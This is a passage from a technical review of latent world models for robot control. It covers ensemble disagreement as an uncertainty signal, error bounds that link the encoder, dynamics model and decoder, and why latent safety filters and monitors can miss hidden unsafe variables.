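Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using only images as input. The agents explored for 3.5 million steps without rewards, then learned each task entirely in imagination. On average, Plan2Explore scored 564. An agent with the same architecture that sought out surprising images (Curiosity) scored 489, and one that explored with random actions scored 342. Dreamer, which received the task's rewards throughout, scored 695.

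Results varied a lot between tasks. Plan2Explore had the best score of the reward-free agents on ten of the 20 tasks, Curiosity on six and random actions on four. Half of Plan2Explore's average lead over Curiosity comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where it scored 793 and Curiosity scored 57. Planning more than one step ahead also helped. A version that used the same disagreement signal but looked only one step ahead did worse on all eight tasks for which Sekar and colleagues report it, scoring 9 instead of 784 at making a two-legged robot run.

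In offline learning, the best comparison is between LOMPO and a similar latent-space method without the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues scale the scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The walking, valve and pen results are averages over three datasets of different quality:

| Task | LOMPO | No penalty | Imitation of the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 81 | 49 | 11 |
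| Turning a valve | 90 | 86 | 22 |
| Flipping a pen | 91 | 2 | 45 |
| Opening a door, mixed data | 96 | 0 | 72 |
| Opening a door, expert data only | 0 | 0 | 97 |

LOMPO closed a drawer with a real robot arm in 19 of 25 trials, while the method without the penalty and two others never succeeded. But it failed completely at opening the door when all the data came from an expert. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a dynamics model from such narrow data. The penalty can discourage a policy from straying outside the training data, but it doesn't improve the model.

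LOVE's results suggest that ensembles help even when the agent doesn't seek out disagreement. On four tasks with rare rewards, Dreamer scored 46% lower than LOVE on average, but a version of LOVE that maximized the average predicted return was only 11% behind. Dreamer with a bonus for disagreement about latents was 35% behind on those tasks. It was also 35% behind on eight standard tasks, where Dreamer without the bonus was 29% behind. Seyde and colleagues argue that such a bonus attracts the agent to uncertainty that has nothing to do with the task. Scores varied widely between runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

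Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, added disagreement about predicted rewards to DreamerV3. Over an imagined rollout of length $L$, the bonus is

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t'=t}^{t+L}\Big[\bar r_{t'} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\hat r_{k,t'} - \bar r_{t'})^2\Big]$$

where $\hat r_{k,t'}$ is the reward that follows from member $k$'s prediction and $\bar r_{t'}$ is the members' average. The agent learned slightly faster on the Atari game Krull. There was also a mild benefit on a task of catching a ball in a cup when the weight of the bonus changed during training. Bierling and colleagues call the gains modest, and they had only two runs per setting. The bonus also includes the average predicted reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

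Ensemble disagreement can work as an exploration bonus if it leads the agent to places where the agent will learn something, and as a penalty if it keeps the policy away from the worst errors. Neither use requires disagreement to measure error accurately, so its success in them is weak evidence that a prediction with low disagreement is right.

### What the inference from agreement assumes

To conclude from low disagreement that a prediction is right about the physical world, one needs four premises:

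1. The latent keeps what matters. If the encoder drops the weight of a box, the members can agree on the next latent and predict it correctly while the box falls.
2. Unfamiliar images receive unfamiliar latents. Otherwise the members see a familiar input, on which training has already made them agree.
3. The members disagree in proportion to their real error.
4. This link holds through long rollouts, in which the model's own predictions become its inputs.

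The encoder can violate the first two premises however good the ensemble is, and a link that holds for single steps can fail over long rollouts. The third premise is about the ensemble and can fail even with a perfect encoder.

### Does disagreement grow with error?

For any true value $y$, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + D$$

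The first part is the squared error of the members' average, and the second is their disagreement. In the example with a true value of 2.0, the average squared error is 1.004, of which 1 comes from the shared error and 0.004 from disagreement. High disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong, at least in latent coordinates, but low disagreement sets no limit on the error, because the shared error can be any size. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ensembles of judges that score responses, and adds that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error without some external reference or further assumptions.

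The third premise thus requires the shared error to rise and fall with the disagreement. This is plausible when both come from a lack of data, but less plausible when the error comes from something that more data wouldn't change, such as networks that are too small or an architecture with the wrong structure.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error on images of a simulated running robot. The ensemble had five predictors with different starting weights, which shared the frozen DINOv2 encoder that DINO-WM uses. With actions from a policy trained on the task, which resembled the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error in the predicted features was 0.68 (1 means the two orderings match, and 0 means they are unrelated). With random actions it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.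 A further experiment varied the starting situations and the actions separately. Disagreement ranked the errors less accurately as either moved away from the training data, where an agent would need it most.

Disagreement tracked error better in other architectures. Across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations and actions, the correlation between each architecture's own disagreement signal and error was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWM. Part of this correlation may arise because unfamiliar cases have both more disagreement and more error. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the DINOv2 predictors, on which Vakalis had developed the combination, but slightly worsened it for the other two. Disagreement alone is therefore the safer default, although none of these correlations show that the amount of disagreement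 matches the amount of error.

Singh tested whether ensemble disagreement in RWM-U predicts both the ranking and the size of errors. RWM-U works on joint readings, not images, so an encoder can't be responsible for the results. Across 20 recorded trajectories, disagreement among the five ensemble members ranked errors very well, with a correlation of 0.83 at one step and 0.90 over 100 steps. It also ranked them better than two signals that need no ensemble, the number of steps predicted so far and the size of the predicted movement. But the squared error one step ahead was 174 times what the disagreement implied (95% interval 82 to 255).

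One reason is that the members are small output networks on top of one recurrent network, so each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) notes in a related analysis that such members can disagree only about information already in the shared state. LOMPO's members also read from a shared memory, so the same criticism should apply to them. Singh retrained the model with shared and with fully separate members. On data that neither version was trained on, the squared error was 7.6 times the implied value for the shared design and 2.6 times for the separate one. The comparison uses only four trajectories, but it suggests that separate training reduces the problem without solving it.

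How much this underestimation matters depends on how the disagreement is used. If disagreement were always too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight would compensate, and an exploring agent could ignore the factor. A robot that has to know whether its prediction is within two centimetres would need to correct for it. In RWM-U, the factor also grew with the length of the prediction, so a single correction wouldn't work for all lengths. Singh didn't train any policies, so the practical effect is unknown.

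Even separately trained members can share an error. In another test, Vakalis started the simulated robot from the same state several times, varied the actions slightly and checked whether the models predicted the effect on its speed five steps later. A linear readout from the latents of the real outcomes explained about 39% of the variance in the effect. With the latents that the five DINOv2 predictors produced, the same readout explained between 0 and 6%, because all five shrank the effect toward zero despite their different starting weights. Averaging their predictions would not correct this error, and it would add little or nothing to their disagreement.

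## How errors in encoder, dynamics model and decoder combine

The encoder, dynamics model and decoder all contribute to the error in a predicted image or position, so an ensemble's disagreement would account for only part of that error even if it matched the latent error exactly. A short inequality shows how the three errors combine.

### The basic inequality

Suppose the dynamics model has predicted the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$. When the next image $x_{t+1}$ arrives, the encoder computes its own latent $z_{t+1}$ from it. The decoder $D$ can turn either latent into an image, so the error of the decoded prediction splits into two parts:

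$$x_{t+1} - D(\hat z_{t+1}) = \underbrace{x_{t+1} - D(z_{t+1})}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{D(z_{t+1}) - D(\hat z_{t+1})}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The decoder's Lipschitz constant $L_D$ is the largest factor by which decoding can stretch the distance between two latents. The size of the whole error is therefore at most

$$\|x_{t+1} - D(\hat z_{t+1})\| \le L_D\,\|z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1}\| + \|x_{t+1} - D(z_{t+1})\|$$

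The same argument works if the decoder outputs a cart's position instead of an image. Suppose $L_D$ is 0.5 metres per unit of latent distance, the predicted latent is off by 0.1, and the position decoded from the encoder's own latent is off by 0.02 m. The predicted position is off by at most 0.07 m. If the encoder stretched every latent tenfold, the latent error would rise to 1 and $L_D$ would fall to 0.05, so the bound would stay the same. This solves, in principle, the problem that latent errors have no fixed scale, but a provable Lipschitz constant for a deep network is often too large to be useful.

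*MotionCore* (2026), which presents a learned simulator of colliding objects, extends the inequality to a rollout of $t$ steps. Let $r_k$ be the latent error of a single prediction that starts from the encoder's latent at step $k$, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics model. Then

$$\|x_t - \hat x_t\| \le \|x_t - D(z_t)\| + L_D\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} L^{\,t-1-k}\, r_k$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the sum after 20 steps is 0.09 if $L$ is 0.9, 0.2 if $L$ is 1 and 0.57 if $L$ is 1.1. The bound is therefore informative only if the latent dynamics expand little or not at all. The reconstruction error enters only once, regardless of rollout length, because the rollout never passes through the decoder.

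### Which part each signal measures

Disagreement between ensemble members reflects only latent prediction error, not reconstruction error, and it does not capture error that the members share.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that ensembles also miss part of the variance. Predictions vary with the randomness of training, such as the starting weights, and with the data collected, but members trained on the same data reflect only the first. They compared a ten-member ensemble with models trained on 20 freshly drawn datasets, in a regression problem with a single input, and found that the ensemble's spread was too small. Where the true function oscillated quickly and there was almost no noise, the ensemble fitted the function badly, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its noise estimate included the misfit. They recommend treating ensemble estimates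 of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

Calibrating the spread wouldn't fix this. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves, for classifiers, that the spread of a model with calibrated epistemic uncertainty cannot encode the model's bias. The paper argues that a calibrated model can still be trusted locally, which is a more optimistic view than that of Jiménez and colleagues.

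The encoder affects both terms of the inequality because its latent is both the input for reconstruction and the target for latent prediction. The dynamics model also starts from the encoder's previous latent, so if the encoder makes the same mistake before and after an action, the prediction can match its target perfectly. Theorems about latent errors have the same limitation. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), for example, bounds the distance between an imagined rollout and the latents that the real environment would produce under the same representation, but those latents need not correspond to the physical state.

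*Two Actions from One State* (2026) does compare latents with the physical state, for a planner that tries to reach a goal image. It assumes a deterministic, fully observed system and takes the correct latent to be a copy of the state that preserves distances. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rep}}$ be the largest encoding error for the starting image and the goal image, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ the error that the dynamics model adds over $H$ steps. The model's estimate of the remaining difference between the final state and the goal is then off by at most

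$$(1 + L^H)\,\varepsilon_{\text{rep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$$

The dynamics can multiply an error in the starting latent by up to $L^H$, while an error in the goal latent enters unchanged. With $L = 1.1$ and $H = 10$, an encoding error of 0.05 in both latents can contribute up to 0.18 in total, even if the dynamics model is perfect. An ensemble of dynamics models could at best estimate the transition error $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$.

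### A knocked camera

In a simple example, a fixed camera films a cart on a long straight track. The latent is the cart's position in metres, and each action moves the cart 0.05 m. After step 2, someone knocks the camera, and from then on the cart appears 0.3 m to the right of its true position.

| Step | True position | Encoder's position | Position predicted one step earlier | Latent prediction error | Physical error of the prediction |
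|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.30 |

Disagreement stays low throughout because the training data contain many carts that moved by 0.05 m from about 1.5 m. Surprise, the divergence between the prior and the posterior, rises only at step 3. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it reaches 4.5 nats at that step and is zero afterwards. The only large latent error also occurs at step 3, when the prediction is physically correct and the encoder's target is wrong. From step 4 on, the latent error is zero, but every prediction is off by 0.3 m.

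Image reconstruction doesn't reveal the problem either, because the decoder draws the cart at 1.50 m, where the camera shows it. If the decoder instead outputs a position and we compare it with the true position, the fault appears in the inequality as a reconstruction error of 0.3 m. But computing that error requires a second measurement of the cart's position.

A planner that should stop the cart at 2.00 m would stop it at 1.70 m. If its goal were an image taken after the knock, the goal latent would have the same offset as the current latent, and the cart would stop in the right place. The bound in *Two Actions from One State* adds the sizes of the two encoding errors, so it doesn't account for their cancellation.

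The example depends on several assumptions:

- The shifted images look like ordinary images of a cart further along the track. A real knock also shifts the walls and the track, and an encoder that used them as landmarks might place the cart correctly or produce an unfamiliar latent.
- The apparent positions lie within the range of the training data. Otherwise disagreement might rise.
- The physics is the same all along the track. If the track ended at a wall at 2.00 m, the cart would hit it while appearing to be at 2.30 m, and the surprise would return.
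- The model adopts the new position at once. If each update moved its estimate only halfway to the image, the gap would halve at every step and the surprise would fall to a quarter. An encoder that infers speed from several frames would also mistake the jump for a burst of speed until the old frames dropped out of its input.
- No other sensor reports the true position, and the robot receives no reward that depends on it.

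Real camera shifts will rarely meet all of these conditions, but *GS-VLA* (2026) reports that even small changes in viewpoint can substantially degrade a robot policy that acts on images. *MoVie* (2023) adapts to a new view without rewards by freezing the dynamics model and adjusting the encoder until the latents again follow the learned dynamics. This can help when the new view causes prediction errors. In the cart example, the prediction error is already zero from step 4 on, so the method would have nothing to correct.

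Some other faults keep producing errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, consider robots whose actuators distort every command, for instance by rotating or scaling each movement. Their method searches for the distortion that makes a frozen world model's predictions best match the observed latents. On a real arm, it found an offset in the base joint that the joint sensors didn't register, and correcting for this offset reduced the reaching error from 36 mm to 3–5 mm. The method works because every command produces a slightly wrong movement that is visible in the camera images, whereas the knocked camera shows a normal movement in the wrong place.

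The size of the prediction error would have been a weaker guide, even here. Li and colleagues prove that this error can fall after a fault. For example, a weakened motor moves the arm less, and the model may predict small movements more accurately.

### From latent losses to value errors

The knocked camera goes undetected because every check compares the encoder's output with itself. Rewards come from outside the encoder, so they can serve as an independent reference. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses them to prove a bound on the error in predicted long-run reward.

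Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $R$ and $P$ the true reward and transition distribution, and $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ the model's versions. The bound uses the largest reward error and the largest transition error over all states and actions:

$$L_R = \sup_{s,a}\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \sup_{s,a} W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

Here $\phi P$ is the distribution of the encoded next state. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If everything is deterministic, $W$ is the distance between the predicted latent and the encoded next state.

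Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with a discount of $\gamma$ per step, and let $\bar Q^\pi$ be the model's estimate. Then

$$\big|Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The formula sums errors over time. Each step adds at most $L_R$ of reward error and $L_P$ of latent error, and $K_V$ converts the latent error into an error in future reward.

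The result has four conditions. The environment must be a Markov decision process, meaning that $s$ contains everything needed to predict what happens next, which a single camera image usually doesn't. The policy must choose its actions from the latent. The losses must be true worst cases. Finally, the policy's value in the model must be $K_V$-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most $K_V$ per unit of latent distance. For the model's optimal policy, Gelada and colleagues show that this holds with

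$$K_V = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P} \quad\text{if}\quad K_P < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where $K_R$ and $K_P$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model's reward and transition functions. They call the restriction on $K_P$ relatively strong, although it becomes unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

The bound can be too loose to be useful even when both losses are small. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, both losses are 0.01, and $K_R$ and $K_P$ are 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value error is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it rules out nothing. Unstable dynamics also loosen the bound. If $K_P$ is 1.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, it rises from 1 to 9.1 on the scale from 0 to 10.

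The reward loss also penalizes an encoder that gives every state the same latent. Gelada and colleagues found that training tended to reach this solution early and then had to escape it. They also prove that if both worst-case losses are zero, the encoder never gives two states the same latent if their values differ under any policy that meets the Lipschitz condition. The guarantee doesn't cover information that has no effect on reward, though such information might matter for a later task or a safety rule.

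### Why training losses stop certifying anything after a shift

A finite set of recordings is not enough to measure the worst-case loss over all states, so Gelada and colleagues also prove that average losses bound the average value error. Both averages must be over the states the evaluated policy visits and the actions it takes there.

An average loss can hide a large error in a rare state. If the model's reward is wrong by 20 in a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps, the average loss rises by only 0.002. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a planner turns such an error into a failure. The old policy almost never enters one region, where the model predicts a reward of 20 but the real rewards are negative. The best policy according to the model leads the agent straight to that region.

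How much an average loss can grow depends on how much more often the new situations occur. If $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ the new one and $\ell$ the error, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\Big] \le \max\Big(\frac{q}{p}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]$$

If no situation is more than ten times as common under $q$ as under the training distribution $p$, the average error can grow at most tenfold. If $q$ includes situations that never occur under $p$, the ratio of their probabilities is infinite and the training loss does not limit the average error under $q$.

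Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a new policy in an unchanged environment. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the new policy increases the probability of any action. The term $1-\gamma$ in the denominator becomes $1/C-\gamma$, so $C$ must stay below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising $C$ from 1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee holds only if the new policy makes no action more than about 1% more likely. The theorem also limits how far action probabilities can fall and requires episodes that eventually end.

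A change of policy can also expose a fault in the encoder. Delgrange and colleagues built a maze with two corridors that look equally good to an agent that always moves right. Moving up at the end of one corridor earns a large reward, but moving up at the end of the other brings a large penalty. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model, gave both end cells the same latent and scored about 4.8. Their own method kept the cells apart and scored about 8. While the agent always moved right, merging the cells did not reduce its reward, so training on that data did not push the encoder to separate them.

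None of these policy bounds cover the knocked camera, because the knock changes how states produce images. One could include the camera's angle in the state, but then the states after the knock would have zero probability in the training data. A worst-case loss would include the model's wrong reward predictions in those states, but the loss on the old recordings is the same before and after the knock.

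### Testing encoder and dynamics separately

In a simulator, the true state is available, so researchers can check the encoder and the dynamics model directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this in October 2026 for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. In their notation, $f$ is the true transition, $\hat f$ the learned one, and $r$ the map from a physical state to its latent, which combines the camera and the encoder. A faithful model satisfies

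$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

and its $r$ is injective, meaning that no two states share a latent.

To measure how closely a model satisfies the equation, they introduced latent rollout consistency. The model encodes the start of a recorded episode, predicts $H$ steps from the recorded actions without further images, and arrives at $\hat z_{e,H}$ for episode $e$. The encoder then computes $z_{e,H}$ from the images of the real episode. With $\bar z_H$ as the average encoded latent over all episodes,

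$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\|^2}$$

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than always predicting the average latent, and a negative score means worse than that. Scaling all coordinates by the same factor doesn't change the score, but coordinates with more variance count for more. If a pole's velocity accounts for 1% of the variance, a model that always predicts the average velocity can still score 99%.

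Before testing learned models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider corrupted the parts of an artificial one. On the cart-and-pole task, the planner used the true simulator as its dynamics model. They added increasing amounts of random noise in three settings:

| Representation | Noise added to | Can a small network recover the state? | What happened to consistency and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Dynamics | Yes, perfectly | Both fell together |
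| Invertible nonlinear mixture of the state | Dynamics | Yes, but a linear readout does poorly | Both fell together |
| The same mixture | Encoder | Yes, mostly | Consistency collapsed, while reward could stay high |

A test of the encoder alone can miss a broken dynamics model, and a low consistency score doesn't show which part caused it. In the third setting, exact dynamics amplified the encoder's errors over the 30 steps of the consistency test. The reward probably stayed high because the planner encoded a new observation before every action, so the errors didn't build up. Replanning helps against random noise of this kind, but it wouldn't remove a constant offset like the one from the knocked camera.

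They then trained the three architectures on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a two-joint arm that reaches for a target. Each architecture was trained once on true states, including velocities, and once on pixels. The evaluation used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. To test what the latents contained, they trained small networks to recover each physical quantity from them, and reported the error as a percentage of the shuffled control's error.

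From pixels, consistency fell faster with the length of the rollout than it did from states. In most conditions, the position error was between 0 and 7%, with little difference between states and pixels. Velocity errors mostly ranged from 3 to 22% and were clearly larger for pixels. Prediction errors were also largest when the system moved fast. On the cart and pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a further set of pixel models whose encoder also received the true velocities:

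| Model | Consistency at 10 steps: states | Pixels | Pixels and velocities | Velocity error: states | Pixels | Pixels and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 10.2% | 1.3% |

Missing velocities explain much of the gap for TD-MPC2. Supplying them didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because its posterior received the velocities but its prior did not. Better consistency didn't reliably increase reward either. LeWM with pixels and velocities earned a reward of 178, far below its reward from states.

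DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could both solve tasks with quite inconsistent latents. They may learn shortcuts that suit one task, or their policy and value networks may compensate for a poor dynamics model. In such an agent, latent disagreement could be high without putting task performance at risk.

LeWM's lead over DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may partly reflect its training data. Half of its training episodes came from the same random policy as the evaluation, while the other two models learned from data they had collected themselves, which was less similar to the evaluation data. This can't explain the whole difference between their results from states and from pixels, because both scored above 95% in the same evaluation when trained from states.

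Pixels also pose a problem when no information is missing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart and pole through up to three layers of invertible mixing before giving it to the encoder. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. Its position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to above 1.5% with two. The mixing preserved all the information, but with two or three layers the training objective failed to put it in a form that the dynamics model could predict well. Collecting more varied images might not fix this, and an ensemble trained on the same latents would have the same problem.

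### How collapse can produce high consistency

A model can score well on consistency by encoding very little. If the latent is constant, the score is undefined because the latents have no variance, but a partial collapse is harder to notice. Suppose the table under a robot has a different colour in each episode, and the encoder records only that colour and nothing about the robot. The latents vary between episodes but never change within one, so a dynamics model that copies its input reaches 100% at every horizon. The members of an ensemble would all learn to copy, so they would never disagree.

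In a milder case from the experiments, the single-frame LeWM had a consistency of 79.4% at ten steps, even though its latents were no better than the shuffled control for recovering velocity. TD-MPC2 with three frames encoded velocity much better but had far lower consistency.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore report consistency together with the errors in recovering the physical state. Small recovery errors rule out encoders that discard a variable everywhere, but they don't prove that the encoder is injective. Because the error is averaged over test episodes, it can be small even if the encoder gives the same latent to a few states with important differences.

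## What the encoder leaves out

Low disagreement is evidence about the physical world only if the latent keeps the physical details that matter. Every encoder discards some information because the latent is much smaller than the images. Most of this loss is harmless, since a robot can pour coffee without encoding the wallpaper. Losing a quantity that affects safety is dangerous, and how dangerous depends on how that quantity behaves after the encoder drops it.

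A fiber is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent. If an encoder keeps a box's position but not its weight, a light box and a heavy box in the same place are in the same fiber. Anything computed from the latent alone, including an ensemble's disagreement, has the same value for both boxes. When the encoder also uses past images, two situations share a fiber only if their past and current images together map to the same latent.

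An encoder can map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent, either because the camera doesn't show the difference, as with the temperature of a pan, or because the encoder drops a difference that the image shows. A better encoder can recover information that is in the images. If the information isn't there, the robot needs another sensor or a history from which it can infer the missing quantity. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds that a latent can be good enough for predicting reward and still lack a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe and unsafe actions.

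### A hidden variable that grows

Mootz and colleagues study latent safety filters, which override a robot's action when the world model predicts a failure in latent space. Their central example has only two variables. If $u$ is the action, the first variable, $x_1$, changes at the rate $u + c\,x_2$. The second variable, $x_2$, grows in proportion to the first, at the rate $b\,x_1$, and decays at the rate $a\,x_2$. The encoder keeps only the first variable, so the latent is $z = x_1$. True safety is

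$$h = 1 - x_1 - \ell\,x_2$$

and the system is unsafe when $h$ is negative. One could think of $x_1$ as the position of a flask, which the camera shows, and $x_2$ as the excess heat of a reaction inside it, which the camera doesn't show.

In the worst case, $c$ is 0, so the hidden variable never affects the visible one, and $a$ is negative, so the hidden variable grows by itself. Take $a = -1$ and $\ell = 1$, let the controller do nothing, and start with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.01$. The hidden variable is then $0.01e^t$ and true safety is $1 - 0.01e^t$. It reaches zero when $e^t = 100$, at about $t = 4.6$. A filter that knows only the latent would naturally estimate safety as $1 - z$:

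| Time | Latent | Safety estimated from the latent | Hidden variable | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 4.03 | −3.03 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 29.81 | −28.81 |

The latent model for this system is $\dot z = u$, where the dot means the rate of change. The model is exact, so its prediction error is zero at every moment, including after the failure. Training on more recordings of the same latents wouldn't make the members of an ensemble disagree. Starting the hidden state at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 only delays the failure from $t = 4.6$ to $t = 9.2$.

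Could a cleverer function of the latent do better than $1 - z$? Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function $\phi(z)$ that never exceeds true safety in any state the system can reach. Since $\phi$ has one value per fiber, it can't exceed the lowest safety on that fiber:

$$\phi(z) \le \inf\{h(x) : x \text{ is reachable and has latent } z\}$$

In the example, the fiber over $z = 0$ includes every state the growing variable passes through, so the right-hand side is minus infinity. No finite number satisfies the inequality, so no certificate exists.

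A corollary extends this to runtime monitors. If the hidden variable starts at exactly 0 instead of 0.01, it stays at 0 and true safety remains 1. The latents and actions in that run are identical to those in the failing run. Any monitor that uses only past latents and actions must therefore give the same output in both runs, whether it measures prediction error, disagreement or anything else. It either misses the failure or raises a false alarm in the safe run. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that can detect the hidden variable from a source outside the latent, such as the raw image.

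Mootz and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which a cart balances a pole while moving along a track that extends 2 m to each side of its middle. If the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed, the latent model can again be exact, because without friction the pole's motion depends only on its own state and the force applied to the cart. They compared two runs in which the pole started at the same small angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 m from the middle, moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The latents were identical throughout, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

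### When a missing variable does less harm

The impossibility proof assumes a hidden variable that grows, can reduce safety without limit, and has no effect on the latent. Changing any of these conditions changes the result.

If the hidden variable is stable, it stays within a limited range. This limits the loss of safety, but the loss can still be large enough to cause a failure. Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, kept the latent at 0.5 and let the hidden variable start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. Because the latent is constant, the safety estimate from it is always 0.5. With a decay rate of $a = 0.8$, the hidden variable never exceeds 0.8, and the worst true safety is 0.1. At $a = 0.5$, it settles at 1 and the worst true safety is 0. If the decay is even slower, the system becomes unsafe, but the latent and the estimate stay the same.

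Now suppose that $c$ isn't zero, so the hidden variable influences how the latent moves. One can then recover it from the latent's rate of change:

$$x_2 = \frac{\dot z - u}{c}$$

An error of 0.01 in measuring $\dot z$ becomes an error of 0.1 in the hidden variable when $c = 0.1$. When $c = 0.001$, it becomes an error of 10, which makes the estimate useless here. A model with memory could learn this kind of inference, but it is an open problem how long it would need and how much noise it could tolerate when the influence is weak.

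Sometimes the robot could create such a trace itself. The two runs in the proof match under one fixed controller, but in a nonlinear system a different action might make them differ. For example, a robot that can't see a box's weight can lift the box slightly and watch how the arm responds. In a linear system, trying different actions doesn't help, because if one sequence of actions fails to distinguish two states, every other sequence fails too.

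The hidden variable's effect on safety may also level off. If $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell\tanh(x_2)$, the hidden variable can never lower $h$ by more than $\ell$, since $\tanh$ stays below 1. The function $1 - z - \ell$ is then a valid certificate, even though the hidden variable still grows unobserved. With $\ell = 0.5$, the filter has to keep $z$ below 0.5 instead of 1, so it gives up a good deal of usable space to guard against a worst case that may never happen.

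### Two margins for a latent certificate

Except where no guarantee is possible, a latent filter can still guarantee something about the physical system, but with a margin. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives part of this margin. It considers a barrier function $\phi(z)$, a score that is positive where the filter treats the latent as safe. The filter permits only actions for which the model predicts that the score will fall no faster than $\alpha\phi$. This limit tightens as the score falls, and at zero the score may not fall any further.

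Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the latent's true rate of change and the model's prediction, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. On the real system, the score then satisfies

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\phi - L\gamma$$

The right-hand side is zero at $\phi = -L\gamma/\alpha$, so a score that starts above this value can't fall below it. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, model error lowers this bound by 0.05.

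This argument concerns the score, which is the same for every state on a fiber. Lutkus and colleagues handle the difference between fiber and state by counting a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the example with the growing variable, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so no latent counts as safe and their theorem, though still true, has nothing to certify.

Mootz and colleagues instead measure how much safety varies along a fiber. They pick a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the largest drop in safety from that state to any other reachable state on the same fiber:

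$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big)$$

If $\bar D$ is the largest defect over all reachable fibers, true safety satisfies

$$h(x(t)) \ge -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\Big)$$

The bound also requires that the score not exceed true safety at the reference states, and the designer has to ensure this. In the stable example with $a = 0.8$ and the reference at $x_2 = 0$, the defect is 0.4. With a model-error margin of 0.05 added, true safety could fall to −0.45. To guarantee that true safety stays above zero, the filter has to include this 0.45 margin in its score, and the designer must then check again that the robot can enforce the stricter limit.

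The defect has nothing to do with how well the model predicts latents, so a better dynamics model does not reduce it.

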